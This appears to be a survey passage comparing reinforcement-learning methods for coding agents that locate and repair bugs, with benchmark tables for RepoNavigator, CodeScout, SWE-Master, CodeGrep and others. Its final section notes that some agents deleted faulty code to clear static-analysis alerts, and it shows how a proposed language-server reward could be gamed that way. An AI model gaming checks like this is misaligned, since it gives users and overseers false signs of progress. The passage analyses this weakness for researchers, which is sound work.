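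GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a wasted search in attempt 1 becomes more likely too. *A^2Agent* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the agent whenever a call first uncovers correct code, and by comparing calls that followed the same earlier calls. The agent has six search tools and an 8-billion-parameter model. The finer rewards raised its F1 for naming files on SWE-bench Verified from 67.5% with plain GRPO to 73.3%. This gain comes from the training method, not the tools. The method also rewards the agent for including in its answer the correct code it has seen. With earlier training methods, in more than 40% of failures the agent had seen a correct location but left it out of its answer.

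### RepoNavigator and its single tool

Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained an agent called RepoNavigator (*One Tool Is Enough*, first released in December 2025 and published at ICML 2026). Its only tool, `jump`, takes a file and a symbol and uses the language server pyright to return the code that defines the symbol. They trained the agent on about 4,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each, using the reward in the example above. They had dropped any task on which all 16 trial attempts scored zero.

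The experiments used three sizes of Qwen2.5 on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The table shows F1 for identifying functions on Verified. OrcaLoca, which has five search tools, was the best untrained competing method at every model size.

| Model size | OrcaLoca, untrained | RepoNavigator, untrained | RepoNavigator, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.7% | 16.2% | 27.5% |
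| 14B | 22.8% | 25.6% | 29.2% |
| 32B | 28.7% | 27.1% | 34.1% |

Without training, RepoNavigator's single tool beat OrcaLoca at only one of the three model sizes, so its lead at the other two depends on training, which OrcaLoca didn't get. Training also raised RepoNavigator's scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.8 to 5.4 points.

One rival, RepoSearcher, had five tools and did get reinforcement learning, after first being trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the 7B model, its F1 for functions was 27.4%, almost the same as RepoNavigator's. RepoSearcher's longer lists contained 63% of the right functions, compared with 27% for RepoNavigator's. Wrong entries in a long list lower F1, but such a list might still be more useful to a repair agent that can check several candidates. With the 32B model, RepoNavigator's F1 was clearly higher, at 34.1% to RepoSearcher's 29.1%.

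Imitating recorded runs was enough to produce most of the 7B model's gain, raising its F1 from 16.2% to 25.4%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 27.5%, and using both raised it to 27.0%. Rewarding successful tool calls seems to have helped a little. The overlap between predicted and correct functions (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) was 26.4% with that part of the reward and 24.3% without it.

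### Is one tool enough?

Zhang and Duan's team argue that extra tools make training harder. They retrained the 7B model with other tools added to `jump`, rewarding only the final answer:

| Tools | Overlap with the correct functions |
|---|---|
| `jump` | 24.3% |
| `jump` and a repository outline | 24.0% |
| `jump`, class lookup and function lookup | 21.4% |
| All four | 13.7% |

The agent with all four tools ended up scoring lower than the untrained agent with only `jump`, which scored 15.5%. This looks more like a failure of training than evidence that the extra tools were useless. A²Agent shows that a small model can learn to use six tools. Its 4B model reached a file-level F1 of 72.6% on Verified, compared with 67.8% for RepoNavigator's 32B model.

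It is also not clear that `jump` is the best choice for an agent with one tool. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that had only a terminal, and also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 without further training. With the terminal, Claude's F1 was 82.0% for files and 61.8% for functions, while RepoNavigator's developers had measured 79.9% and 43.6% with `jump`. The two studies determined the correct functions differently, so the file scores are the safer comparison. A terminal also gives access to many commands, even though it counts as one tool. During training, though, CodeScout's 14B model gradually stopped using most of them and settled on `rg` (a fast version of `grep`) and `sed`, which it used to read parts of files.

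RepoNavigator's prompt also named a file and function to start from, which agents don't normally get. The prompts of the rivals its developers tested did the same. An agent with only `jump` needs such a starting point because it can't search. It also can't move from a function to its callers. In the ten-line username program, it can go from `register` to `is_valid` and on to `PATTERN`, but not from `is_valid` back to `register`. The paper argues that repeated jumps can reach almost any code that needs to change, but that is true only if jumps from the starting point lead to the faulty code.

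All of these tests used Python. RepoNavigator's developers expect the method to work with any language that has a suitable language server, but they haven't tested this.

The claim is weakest for whole repairs, which also require editing and usually testing. RepoNavigator does neither, so its developers passed its answers to the repair stage of another system, Agentless. With Qwen2.5-14B, Agentless resolved 14.7% of the Verified tasks using the untrained agent's locations and 15.0% using the trained agent's, a difference of one or two tasks in 500. CodeScout's 14B model helped a 4B repair agent more, raising its resolve rate from 13.4% to 17.2%, but part of that gain may come from using a larger model to search. A 30B repair agent improved only from 45.2% to 46.0%, although it reached 52.0% when given the correct locations.

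### Training can replace some of what a tool provides

*Small Agents with Semantic Search* separates the two effects most clearly, because it trained matching agents with and without colgrep. Both started from Qwen3-1.7B and had a terminal. Each first imitated runs made with its own tools and then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of the right files that each agent named on SWE-bench Lite, averaged over five runs.

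| Search tool | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | 26.1% | 60.9% | 70.6% |
| colgrep | 56.5% | 71.7% | 72.7% |

Before training, colgrep more than doubled the model's recall, giving it a 30-point lead over `grep`. That lead shrank to 2 points as training taught the `grep` agent to search well. On a benchmark of seven other languages, the lead shrank from 29 points to 4. After training, the colgrep agent still used 29% fewer tokens and, with the index already built, took 44% less time on an ordinary processor. However, the agent trained with `grep` was much better at naming functions on SWE-bench Lite, with an F1 of 25.1% against 9.5% for the colgrep agent.

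Training can also improve an agent's answers without improving its search. CodeScout's 14B model named 71% of the right files on Verified before training and 69% afterwards. Its precision rose from 36% to 71%, so at the file level it mainly learned to leave out wrong files. It also found more of the right functions, with recall rising from 24% to 40%.

### SWE-Master learns to use a language server

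RepoNavigator and CodeScout only find code. *SWE-Master* (February 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to carry out whole repairs with a shell and a file editor. The original model resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate successful runs by stronger models raised this to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded passing every test raised it to 61.4%.

Early in reinforcement learning, about a fifth of runs reached a limit before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing and rerunning tests. Around 24% of those runs already contained a working patch, so the developers had the harness submit the patch automatically, for half the usual reward.

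The agent was given language-server tools only after that. It was then trained further on runs in which stronger models had used these tools correctly, mixed with some of its earlier training examples.

| | Before | After adding the tools and training |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Turns per task | 111.2 | 91.7 |
| Input tokens per task | 5.55 million | 4.23 million |

The agent solved about as many tasks with 24% fewer input tokens, but according to the paper, the further training accounts for part of the saving. Measuring that part would require comparing the agent with a version given the same amount of extra training but no new tools. When MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 received the tools without training, they took only 6% and 3% fewer turns, compared with 18% fewer for the trained agent. The models differ, but this suggests that training contributed a good deal.

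### CodeGrep searches for another agent

A developer can also leave the coding agent unchanged and train a separate model to find files for it. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 14B model with tools to search text, match file names and read files. The model has up to four turns to produce a short list of files, which the harness adds to the prompt of the coding agent, OpenHands running a 30B model.

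In django-15278, a database migration crashed, and the issue mentioned `oauth2`, a name that appears nowhere in Django's code. OpenHands searched for that name and produced no patch in 74 actions. When given CodeGrep's list of files, which included the right one, it fixed the bug in 15 actions.

With CodeGrep, the agent resolved 135 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 129 without it (27.0% versus 25.8%). Both versions solved 96 of the same tasks, while 39 were solved only with CodeGrep and 33 only without it. The 95% interval for the difference in resolve rate runs from about −2 to +5 percentage points. The token savings are more convincing. On the 96 shared tasks, the agent used 15% fewer tokens with CodeGrep, although this count appears to leave out the tokens CodeGrep itself used.

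Precision alone can't explain the token savings, though the paper attributes them to a precision threshold. Lists from the keyword formula BM25 had a precision of 0.375 and raised token use on solved tasks, an embedding model's lists had 0.445 and made little difference, and CodeGrep's had 0.677 and saved tokens. These results fit a threshold, but the first version of CodeGrep had a precision of 0.641 and cut tokens on solved tasks by only 0.6%, less than the 7% saved with the embedding model.

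That first version had the same tools and base model as the final one, but its reward also scored line numbers that OpenHands never used, and penalised the model for making many calls per turn. The final version scored only the choice of files and applied a different adjustment for the number of calls. Token use on solved tasks fell from 627,000 with the first version to 514,000 with the final one, so better training can account for most of the saving. The study didn't measure the full effect of training, because it didn't test an untrained 14B model in the same role.

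### A reward from the language server

Language servers and compilers can also supply the reward itself. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes scoring every step by how it changes what these programs report. Let $D_t$ be the number of errors and warnings after step $t$, $S_t$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how safe an edit is to apply, and $A_t$ the software's confidence that it has identified the right symbol. $E_t$ is 1 if the tool fails and 0 otherwise. With the weights from Zhang's examples, the reward is

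$$r_t=0.5(D_{t-1}-D_t)+0.4(S_t-S_{t-1})+0.1(A_t-A_{t-1})-0.5E_t$$

If a rename cuts the number of errors from 5 to 2, passes its safety check and raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.94, the agent receives a reward of 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924. If a step changes nothing and fails with an editing conflict, the agent receives −0.5. Scoring each step shows which ones helped, whereas a test result at the end gives one score for the whole run.

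Zhang built software to calculate the reward but didn't train a model with it, so its effect on tool use or repairs is unknown. An agent can't increase its reward by adding errors and then removing them, because the two changes cancel out, but it can do so by deleting faulty code, as some agents did to clear static-analysis alerts. Zhang intends the reward to supplement one for completing the task, so their relative weights matter. If passing the tests earned 1 point, an agent that deleted a function containing three errors and then failed the tests would still earn 1.5 points.
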